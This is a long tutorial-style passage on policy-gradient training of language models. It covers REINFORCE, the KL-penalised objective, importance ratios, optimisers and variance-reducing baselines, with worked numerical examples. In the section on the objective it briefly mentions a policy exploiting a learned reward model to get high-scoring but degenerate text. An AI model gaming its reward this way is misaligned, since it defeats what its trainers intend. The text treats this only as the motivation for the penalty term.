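# Policy-gradient methods for language models: REINFORCE, baselines and PPO as update rules for post-training

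## What reinforcement learning optimises in a language model

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust a model's weights so that its sampled outputs earn a higher average reward. Developers of large language models use them in post-training, which follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers then gets it to reply to questions. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, are two rules for updating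 the weights from those answers and scores.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the language model generates one or more completions for each prompt. A completion is the whole generated text, up to and including the special token that marks its end. A grader gives each completion a number, called the reward. The program uses the completions and rewards to compute a change to the model's weights, applies it, and starts the next round with the updated model.

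Lambert (2026) writes in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a run can last thousands or even millions of batches, though the prompt set can be small. By his account, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and the research institute Ai2 used roughly 10,000 for the last stage of its open model Tülu 3. A small set can support a long run because the model writes new completions each time a prompt comes up, and the dataset does not need to contain answers for the model to imitate.

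Reinforcement learning calls whatever chooses the actions a policy. Here the policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over completions given a prompt. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the completion, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for its tokens and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The model produces one token at a time, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole completion is a product:

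$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $y_{<T}$ stands for all the tokens before the last one, and $y_{<t}$ for those before position $t$.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. The reward is zero for every action except the end-of-sequence token, which receives the reward for the entire completion. A 500-token answer therefore gets a single reward, with no indication of which tokens were responsible for it.

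Many implementations treat the whole completion as a single action rather than each token as a separate one. Lambert considers both approaches valid and notes that implementations of either kind normally omit discounting, which weights early rewards above later ones, because the reward is for the completion as a whole.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward comes from people, at one remove. Annotators compare two completions to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then use many such comparisons to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. The usual recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

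$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that the higher-scoring completion is preferred, and a difference of 2 to 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so a score of 3.2 is informative only when compared with the scores of other completions to the same prompt.

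In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the model's output by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the code that the model wrote. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives running code as its example of automatic feedback. The reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lambert's *Lecture 3* slides describe RLHF and RLVR as using the same policy-gradient algorithms with different sources of reward.

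### The objective

Training on reward alone has a known weakness when the reward is a learned one. The reward model has seen a limited range of text, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. A policy that moves far enough will find completions that score highly and read badly; Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a fixed earlier model:

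$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the quantity that training tries to raise. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, first over prompts and then over the completions that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ would generate. $r(x, y)$ is the reward. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy whose weights never change during the run. $\mathrm{KL}$ stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) writes as an average log-ratio:

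$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly, and it grows fastest when the policy assigns high probability to completions that the reference model would hardly ever produce. The coefficient $\beta \ge 0$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence.

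Since both terms are averages over the same completions, the penalty can move inside the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes this substitution, which turns the objective back into plain expected reward with a modified reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy gives a completion four times the probability that the reference model gives it, the log-ratio is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and the penalty subtracts 0.14 from the completion's reward. A completion that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gains a little reward, but averaged over the policy's completions, the penalty never increases the reward. A completion's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so implementations spread the penalty over the tokens, as *Deep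 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, while the reward model's score still arrives at the end.

For $\beta$ above zero the best possible policy has a closed form. It takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. The optimal policy gives the second completion a probability of 0.23 when $\beta = 1$, 0.45 when $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 0.999 when $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0$, a case that *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) treats separately, the objective depends only on reward. Lambert reports that many RLVR setups remove the penalty in this way because a correctness check is harder to exploit than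 a learned score.

Training is still necessary despite the closed form, because turning the tilted weights into probabilities requires a sum over every possible completion, which nobody can compute for real text. Developers instead improve the model's parameters step by step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls PPO "one approximate optimizer" for this objective.

### Two older copies of the model

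The reference model is easy to confuse with the sampling policy, another earlier version of the policy, which generated the current batch of completions. Papers on PPO call the sampling policy the "old" policy and write it $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$. Usage is loose, and Lambert's book in one place uses "reference", in quotation marks, for the weights that generated the batch.

The reference model is part of the objective. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which is also the policy at the start of reinforcement learning (*Direct Advantage Regression*, 2025), but it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, for example. The sampling policy is part of the update rule, the procedure that turns completions and rewards into a gradient step. PPO needs it to compute the importance ratio, which is the probability of a token under the current policy divided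 by its probability under the sampling policy.

In a run that takes four gradient steps per batch, the third step on batch 1,001 involves three different models. The reference model is still the model from before the first batch, the sampling policy is the model after batch 1,000, and the current policy is two steps ahead of the sampling policy. A token could have an importance ratio of 1.02 and still be ten times as probable under the current policy as under the reference model. Without the reference model there is no KL penalty, so the policy may exploit the reward model. The importance ratio requires the sampling policy's probabilities, and without that ratio, according to Lambert's slides, training is limited to one gradient step per batch.

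A batch is on-policy if it came from the policy that the gradient step is about to change, and off-policy otherwise. Its staleness is the number of policy updates since sampling. In the example, the batch is on-policy at the first of the four steps, with a staleness of zero, and off-policy at the third, with a staleness of two.

### Why the gradient has to be estimated

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the final loss back through every operation to each weight. This works only if small changes in the weights produce small, measurable changes in the loss. Supervised fine-tuning meets this condition because the target text is fixed and the loss is a smooth function of the probability the model gives it. Reinforcement learning puts a random draw between the probabilities and the reward. The network outputs a probability for every token in its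 vocabulary, the sampler picks one, and the reward depends only on the tokens picked. A slight change in a weight almost always leaves the pick, and hence the reward, unchanged, but very occasionally it switches the pick to another token and the reward jumps. The derivative of the reward is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models* (2017) noted this problem for networks that generate sequences of discrete symbols.

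A policy with one weight shows why averaging does not help. The policy answers "yes" with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and "no" otherwise, and the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The expected reward is $\sigma(\theta)$, which has a slope of 0.25 at $\theta = 0$, so raising $\theta$ helps. But the reward from each draw, with its random number held fixed, has a slope of zero, so the average of these slopes is zero even over a million draws.

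*Goal-directed Generation of Discrete Structures with Conditional Generative Models* (2020) gives discrete outputs and non-differentiable rewards as two separate reasons to estimate the gradient without backpropagating from the reward. Both apply when the grader is a program that runs tests on code, because the program has no derivative. A reward model is a neural network and does have derivatives, but it takes the chosen tokens as input, and these are still discrete.

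The expected reward is smooth. For one prompt it equals $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$, and every probability in the sum has a derivative. But the sum is too large to compute, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ completions of length 100. Sampling is the usual way to estimate such a sum, but as Lambert points out in his slides, the gradient of a probability distribution is not itself a probability distribution, so it cannot be sampled from. REINFORCE therefore rewrites the gradient as an average over completions drawn from the policy, with each reward entering as a plain number. The same method works wherever a network has to make a discrete choice. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to placing token boundaries, with the ordinary next-token loss serving as the reward.

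The drawback is noise: an estimate from a few dozen completions can point well away from the true gradient, especially if most of them receive no reward. *Goal-directed Generation* lists large samples, variance-reduction terms and a pretrained starting point as the usual remedies. Language-model post-training already starts from a pretrained model.

### The update rule and the optimiser

The "Optimization" in PPO's name invites a further confusion. An update rule such as REINFORCE or PPO ends with a vector $g$, its estimate of the direction in which the objective rises. A separate component, the optimiser, decides how far to move each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest, multiplies by a learning rate $\eta$. Adam, and its common variant AdamW, keep a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares for every weight, and use both:

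$$\text{SGD: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the formula omits some smaller corrections. The signs are positive because the aim is to raise $J$; software usually minimises $-J$, which is equivalent. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also separates the two layers, first writing the step with its learning rate and then listing PPO and two related methods as ways of approximating the gradient in that step.

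Adam is the default optimiser for language models, and *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) calls its use in large-scale training pervasive. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning needs it. They trained models on verifiable rewards with AdamW and with SGD, using both PPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO is a relative of PPO that has no critic and compares several completions to the same prompt. With GRPO and answers limited to about 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.6 on six mathematics and science benchmarks with AdamW and 55.8 with SGD. SGD needed a much larger learning rate, and it saved 15.7 gigabytes of memory on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

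Mukherjee and colleagues report that SGD also matches AdamW under PPO, but this is a generous reading of one result: on AMC, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.4 with AdamW and 37.4 with SGD. Some of the benchmarks are also so small that a single question changes the score by more than three points. All four combinations trained successfully, so PPO can be used with either Adam or SGD. The experiment does not show how SGD would perform with a learned reward model.

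REINFORCE and PPO have five parts between them. The estimator turns sampled completions and rewards into a gradient. A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward before this step to reduce noise, and a critic is a learned network that predicts a baseline at every token. Batch reuse takes several gradient steps on the same completions, using the importance ratio to correct for how the policy has changed since it sampled them. The clip removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a fixed interval around 1.

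## REINFORCE: estimating a gradient from sampled completions

REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the expected reward using completions sampled from the current policy. It multiplies each completion's reward by the gradient of the completion's log-probability with respect to the weights (the score function), then averages these products over the batch.

### The derivation

For one prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over all possible completions, and its gradient is

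$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient acts only on the probability, because the reward for a given text stays the same when the weights change. The terms on the right still lack the probability weights that sampling requires, and the chain rule supplies them. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and substituting this into the sum gives

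$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

This step is the log-derivative trick, from which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, develop REINFORCE, PPO and their successors. The gradient is now an average over the policy's own completions, so a program can draw $N$ of them and compute

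$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x, y^{(i)})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{(i)} \mid x)$$

An estimator is unbiased if its expected value equals the quantity it estimates. Each term of $\hat g$ has the expected value $\sum_y \pi_\theta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \sum_y r\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$, which is the true gradient, and an average of such terms has the same expected value. So $\hat g$ is unbiased even when $N = 1$. The proof assumes that the completions are sampled from $\pi_\theta$, the policy in the score function. If they came from another policy $\mu$, the expected value would be $\sum_y \mu\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, where $\mu$ does not cancel the $\pi_\theta$ in the denominator of the score function.

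A completion with probability 0.8 is sampled four times as often as one with probability 0.2. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) points out that dividing by the probability corrects for this oversampling.

REINFORCE does not differentiate the reward, which only multiplies the score function. In practice, programmers apply automatic differentiation to $r \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ while holding $r$ constant. With $r = 1$, the result would be the gradient of supervised fine-tuning with $y$ as the target text. REINFORCE therefore amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own completions, each weighted by its reward.

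The modified reward $r'$ depends on the weights because its KL penalty contains $\log \pi_\theta$, but this dependence adds nothing to the expected gradient. Differentiating $r'$ adds the term $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$. The expectation equals $\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the gradient of a sum that is always 1, so the term is zero. A training program can therefore compute the penalty when it samples the completion and treat it as a constant afterward. Shen and colleagues describe this as the practice in RLHF with PPO.

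### Williams's rule and the policy gradient theorem

The rule and its name come from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which deals with neural networks whose units choose their outputs at random. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the score function. Williams proved that the average weight change never points in a direction that decreases expected reward, and that it equals the gradient times the learning rate when all weights share one rate. He had no general result on where a long series of steps would end up, and relied on simulations for that.

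Williams also covered networks that act over many time steps and receive one reward at the end, as a language model does when it writes an answer. In his proof, he copies the network once per time step and treats the copies as a single large network with shared weights. The update multiplies the final reward by the sum of the score functions from all the steps.

Sutton and colleagues proved the policy gradient theorem for any Markov decision process. For a fixed starting state it reads

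$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s, a)$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the expected reward still to come after action $a$ in that state. Changing the weights alters both the policy's choices and the states it reaches. In a language model, for example, making one opening word more likely changes which partial completions the policy writes next. Yet the theorem's formula contains no derivative of $d^{\pi}$, so an unbiased estimate does not need a separate term for this effect. Sutton and colleagues add that Williams's theory can be read as already implying the formula.

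### One action or many

The probability of a completion is a product over its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum, and the score function splits in the same way:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Appending a token to the text is a deterministic operation that does not involve the weights, so the environment contributes nothing to this gradient.

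Suppose that the only reward arrives at the end, without discounting, and that the baseline $b(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. If the whole completion is one action, REINFORCE multiplies $r(x, y) - b(x)$ by the score function of the completion. If every token is an action, it multiplies each token's score function by the reward that follows that token, minus the baseline. The reward that follows is $r(x, y)$ at every position, so the common factor comes out of the sum:

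$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r(x, y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \big(r(x, y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The two sides are equal for every sampled completion, not just on average. This equality depends on summing the token terms. Some objectives, including GRPO's, divide each completion's sum by its length. Without a baseline, this estimates the gradient of the expected reward per token instead, so a correct 100-token answer counts five times as much as a correct 500-token answer.

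*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues for the single-action view. Since the text changes deterministically and the grader scores only the finished completion, the paper treats the problem as a bandit, a decision process with one choice and one reward. It reserves the name REINFORCE for this version and calls the token-level version, which has a learned baseline at each token, "Vanilla Policy Gradient". By the identity above, calling tokens actions changes nothing by itself, so any difference between the two must come from the baseline or from rewards at individual tokens.

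Rewards at individual tokens arise when an implementation spreads the KL penalty over the completion. Take three tokens with penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0, followed by a final score of 2. The completion-level rule multiplies all three score functions by the total, 1.6. A token-level rule can use the reward-to-go instead, which counts only the rewards from the current token onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

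The multipliers are then 1.6, 1.7 and 2.0. Leaving out the earlier rewards does not change the expected gradient, as Shen and colleagues show. Once the text before token $t$ is given, the earlier rewards are fixed numbers, and the average score function of the next token is zero:

$$\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

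The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A token cannot influence rewards that came before it, so the omitted products contribute only noise, and removing them usually lowers the variance. Williams had suggested a similar approach for rewards that arrive at every step, treating the task as many overlapping episodes with the same start, but he left out the details.

By the same argument, the baseline can depend on the partial completion. Each token's score function then has its own multiplier, $G_t - b(x, y_{<t})$, instead of sharing one with the whole completion. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged but changes the estimate from a particular completion, so the completion-level and token-level rules become different algorithms in practice.

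### A two-completion example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, A and B, with rewards 11 and 10. The policy has one parameter, a logit $\theta$, and produces A with probability $\pi_\theta(A) = \sigma(\theta) = 0.8$ and B with probability 0.2. For a logistic unit like this one, Williams gives the score function as $y - p$, where $y$ is 1 for A and 0 for B, and $p$ is the probability of A. The score is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ for A and $0 - 0.8 = -0.8$ for B.

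| Completion | Probability | Reward | Score function | Estimate from one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 11 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | −0.8 | −8 |

The mean of the estimates is $0.8 \times 2.2 + 0.2 \times (-8) = 0.16$. This matches the exact gradient, since the expected reward is $10 + \sigma(\theta)$ and its slope is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Training should therefore raise $\theta$ slightly and make A more likely.

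Neither possible sample gives an estimate near 0.16. The variance is

$$0.8 \times 2.2^2 + 0.2 \times (-8)^2 - 0.16^2 \approx 16.65$$

and the standard deviation is about 4.1, some 25 times the gradient itself. A batch would need about 650 completions to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. In a batch of four, a single B is enough to turn the average negative, because three A's contribute 6.6 and one B takes away 8. At least one B appears in 59 per cent of such batches, so more than half of all updates would make the better completion less likely.

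Because both rewards are positive, REINFORCE raises the probability of whichever output it samples, even B. The updates favor A overall only because A is sampled more often and its update, corrected for that frequency, is slightly larger. Williams likened this case to a biased random walk. An unlucky run of B's makes further B's more likely, so the policy always has some chance of settling permanently on B, the worse output.

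If the batch in this example were off-policy, with some other policy producing A and B equally often, the same two estimates would average $-2.9$. The update would then move $\theta$ the wrong way even with unlimited samples.

### Where the variance comes from

Much of the noise in the example comes from the size of the rewards, although only their difference affects the gradient. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the gradient at 0.16, but the estimates become 22.2 and $-88$ and the variance rises to about 1,943. This is a problem in RLHF because the zero point of the reward model's scores is arbitrary. Subtracting a baseline from the reward corrects for this offset.

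Rare completions also make the estimate noisy. B's score function is four times the size of A's, which compensates for B being sampled a quarter as often, so the estimate has to balance many small terms against a few large ones. This happens even when rewards are 0 and 1, with no offset. Suppose a policy with one logit solves a problem 1 per cent of the time. The gradient estimate from one attempt is 0.99 if it succeeds and zero otherwise, so its mean is 0.0099 and its standard deviation is about ten times as large. A batch of 64 attempts has a 53 per cent chance of containing no success, and a batch with no success gives a gradient estimate of exactly zero.

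Longer completions give noisier gradient estimates because the score function of a completion is a sum over its tokens. Each token's term has mean zero given the preceding text, so terms at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add. If those variances are similar, the score function of a 500-token completion has about 500 times the variance of a single token's, and about 22 times the standard deviation. REINFORCE multiplies the entire sum by one reward. When a solution reaches the right answer despite a pointless detour, the detour's tokens receive the same multiplier as those of the decisive step. The detour's contribution averages out only over many completions.

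### REINFORCE before large language models

In Williams's simulations, REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded. The version for episodes with a final reward was especially slow, which he found unsurprising because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all earlier steps. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2000 that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with a learned value function and had attracted relatively little attention. To them, a value function seemed essential for rapid learning.

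Researchers tried policy gradients on language long before RLHF became common. Ahmadian and colleagues trace the single-action view to 2017 papers by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues and by Khanh Nguyen and colleagues. Nguyen's paper used simulated human feedback for machine translation. Ahmadian and colleagues also cite seven papers from 2016 to 2022 as evidence that REINFORCE has high variance and fails when there are as many possible actions as there are in language.

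Their explanation is that these experiments began from random or weak models, whereas RLHF begins from a strong one. In a fine-tuned Llama model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they found that after the first token of a completion, about 60 per cent of the probability fell on the most likely next token and more than 90 per cent on the top 16. They argue that large, erratic updates are much less likely with so few plausible choices at each step. They also report training runs in which completion-level REINFORCE did at least as well as token-level rules.

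The concentration of probability can explain only part of the improvement. For a softmax policy, the expected squared norm of a token's score function with respect to the logits is $1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$. This is almost 1 when all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, and at most 0.64 when one of them has a probability of 0.6. The noise therefore falls by a third or somewhat more, which is useful but hardly enough to make a failing method work. The rewards probably matter more. An untrained network writes gibberish that a grader scores almost uniformly, while a fine-tuned model writes readable answers of varying quality, so its batches contain differences in reward to learn from.

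A random start also cannot explain every failure on the list, because the paper by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues (2022) is about fine-tuning existing language models. A good starting policy does not remove the reward offset either. In the two-completion example, the policy already picks the better answer four times out of five, but the noise in its gradient estimates is still far larger than the gradient.

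## Baselines: reducing variance without changing the expected gradient

Subtracting a baseline close to 10 from both rewards removes most of the noise in the two-completion example. The subtraction does not change the expected gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the completion whose reward it adjusts.

### The proof and its condition

Write $S(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the score function of a completion. With a baseline $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, the expected value of one estimate is

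$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\, S(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\, S(y)\big] - b(x)\, \mathbb{E}\big[S(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta J(\theta) - b(x) \cdot 0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the score function averages to zero and the last term vanishes. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the same proof before asking which baseline is best. The proof works for any $b$. In the example, baselines of 10.8, 0 and −1,000 all give an expected gradient of 0.16, so a bad choice only increases the variance.

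The proof depends on moving $b$ outside the average. A baseline $b(x, y)$ that varies with the sampled completion has to stay inside, where it contributes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(x,y)\, S(y)\big] = \sum_y b(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the gradient of the expected value of $b$, so training raises the average of $r - b$ instead of the average of $r$. If $b$ equals the reward itself, every estimate is zero and the policy learns nothing. A subtler mistake would be to subtract the average reward of completions that have the same length as $y$. The policy could still learn which 200-token answers are better than others, but training would not favor lengths with higher average reward.

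The baseline may be random, as long as it is independent of $y$ given the prompt, so it can depend on other completions to the same prompt. A separate baseline for token $t$ may depend on the tokens before $t$, but not on token $t$ or anything after it.

### The baseline with the least variance

The gradient estimate is a vector, and its variance is its expected squared distance from the mean. Because the mean does not depend on $b$, the variance is

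$$V(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)^2\, \|S\|^2\big] - \|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$$

Setting the derivative $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(r - b)\|S\|^2]$ to zero gives the best baseline for the prompt:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\, \|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}$$

This is an average of the rewards in which each completion counts in proportion to the squared norm of its score function. A completion with a large score function multiplies whatever reward is left after the subtraction by a large vector, so the baseline has to fit that completion's reward most closely. Completing the square shows the cost of missing the optimum:

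$$V(b) = V(b^*) + \mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]\,(b - b^*)^2$$

Weaver and Tao derive the condition for $b^*$ and use it to recover Peter Dayan's earlier result for problems with two possible outputs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) write out the derivation for whole completions in *The Optimal Token Baseline*. They credit the idea to Dayan, to Weaver and Tao, and to Evan Greensmith and colleagues, who analysed variance reduction for policy gradients in 2004.

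In the example the squared score functions are 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B, and their average is 0.16. The optimum is therefore

$$b^* = \frac{0.8 \times 0.04 \times 11 + 0.2 \times 0.64 \times 10}{0.16} = 10.2$$

Dayan's formula gives the same number, $0.2 \times 11 + 0.8 \times 10 = 10.2$, by weighting each reward by the other's probability. The mean reward is $0.8 \times 11 + 0.2 \times 10 = 10.8$.

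| Baseline | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | −8 | 16.65 |
| 10.8 (mean reward) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.058 |
| 10.2 (optimum) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Using the mean as the baseline cuts the variance almost 300-fold. Three completions are enough to bring the standard error below the size of the gradient, whereas REINFORCE without a baseline needed about 650. Both estimates are also positive, so no batch can push the policy towards the worse answer. The optimal baseline removes the noise entirely, but only because the example has two completions and one weight. A single number can make two estimates equal, but not thousands of estimates from completions whose score functions point in different directions.

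The mean is the usual choice in practice, and *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) points out that it is not the optimal one. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, give the exact gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = b^* - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(r, \|S\|^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}$$

The mean reward is the optimal baseline when reward and squared score norm are uncorrelated. In the example, the better answer is also more likely and has the smaller score function. The covariance is therefore negative, and the mean is 0.6 above the optimum. Chung and colleagues expect this to be typical, because training makes high-reward actions more likely, which shrinks their score functions.

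On a hard prompt, the optimal baseline is instead well above the mean reward. If the one-logit policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.01 and the optimal baseline is 0.99. Subtracting the mean therefore lowers the standard deviation of the gradient estimate by only about 1 per cent. A baseline of 0.99 would remove the noise, because this toy policy has only one wrong answer, and making it less likely makes the correct answer more likely by the same amount. When a language model makes one wrong answer less likely, most of the freed probability may go to other wrong answers, so a high baseline does not solve the problem of rare success.

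Weaver and Tao's main theorem, that the optimal constant baseline is the average reward, does not carry over to language models. A language model's completion ends after a finite number of tokens and usually earns a single reward. The theorem concerns a process that runs forever and earns a reward at every step, in the limit where distant rewards count as much as near ones. In that limit, most of the rewards that follow an action have almost nothing to do with it, so their correlation with the score function becomes negligible. In Weaver and Tao's three-state test problem, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward with a discount factor of 0.4 to very near the average with a factor of 0.99.

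### Baselines in use for language models

Nobody knows the mean reward for a prompt in advance, so training programs estimate it. The estimation methods differ mainly in how many extra completions they need. PPO uses its critic instead of extra completions.

| Baseline | Number subtracted | Extra cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Average reward over earlier batches | Almost none | Same for every prompt; lags behind the policy |
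| Greedy completion (ReMax) | Reward of the answer written by always taking the likeliest token | One more completion to generate and grade per prompt | Always 0 or 1 with pass/fail rewards |
| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | Mean reward of the other $k-1$ completions to the prompt | At least two completions per prompt | Zero gradient when all $k$ rewards agree |
| Group mean (GRPO) | Mean reward of all $k$ completions to the prompt | Same as RLOO | Same as RLOO; also shrinks the gradient |
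| Batch mean (REINFORCE++) | Mean reward across all prompts in the batch | Almost none | Same for every prompt |

The moving average is the oldest of these. Richard Sutton proposed the average reward as a comparison term in 1984, and Weaver and Tao's algorithms keep a running average of past rewards. A moving average works well enough if all prompts have similar expected rewards. In RLHF they often do not, because the preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. For example, a reward model may give every answer to one prompt about 8 and every answer to another about 2. A shared baseline of 5 then leaves an offset of about 3 on answers to the first prompt and about −3 on answers to the second.

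ReMax, which Ziniu Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this problem by using the reward of each prompt's greedy completion as that prompt's baseline. The greedy completion depends on the prompt and the current weights but not on the random draw that produced $y$, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. In the two-completion example, the greedy answer is A, so the baseline is 11. The variance is then 0.10, which is higher than with the mean as the baseline but still about 160 times lower than with no baseline.

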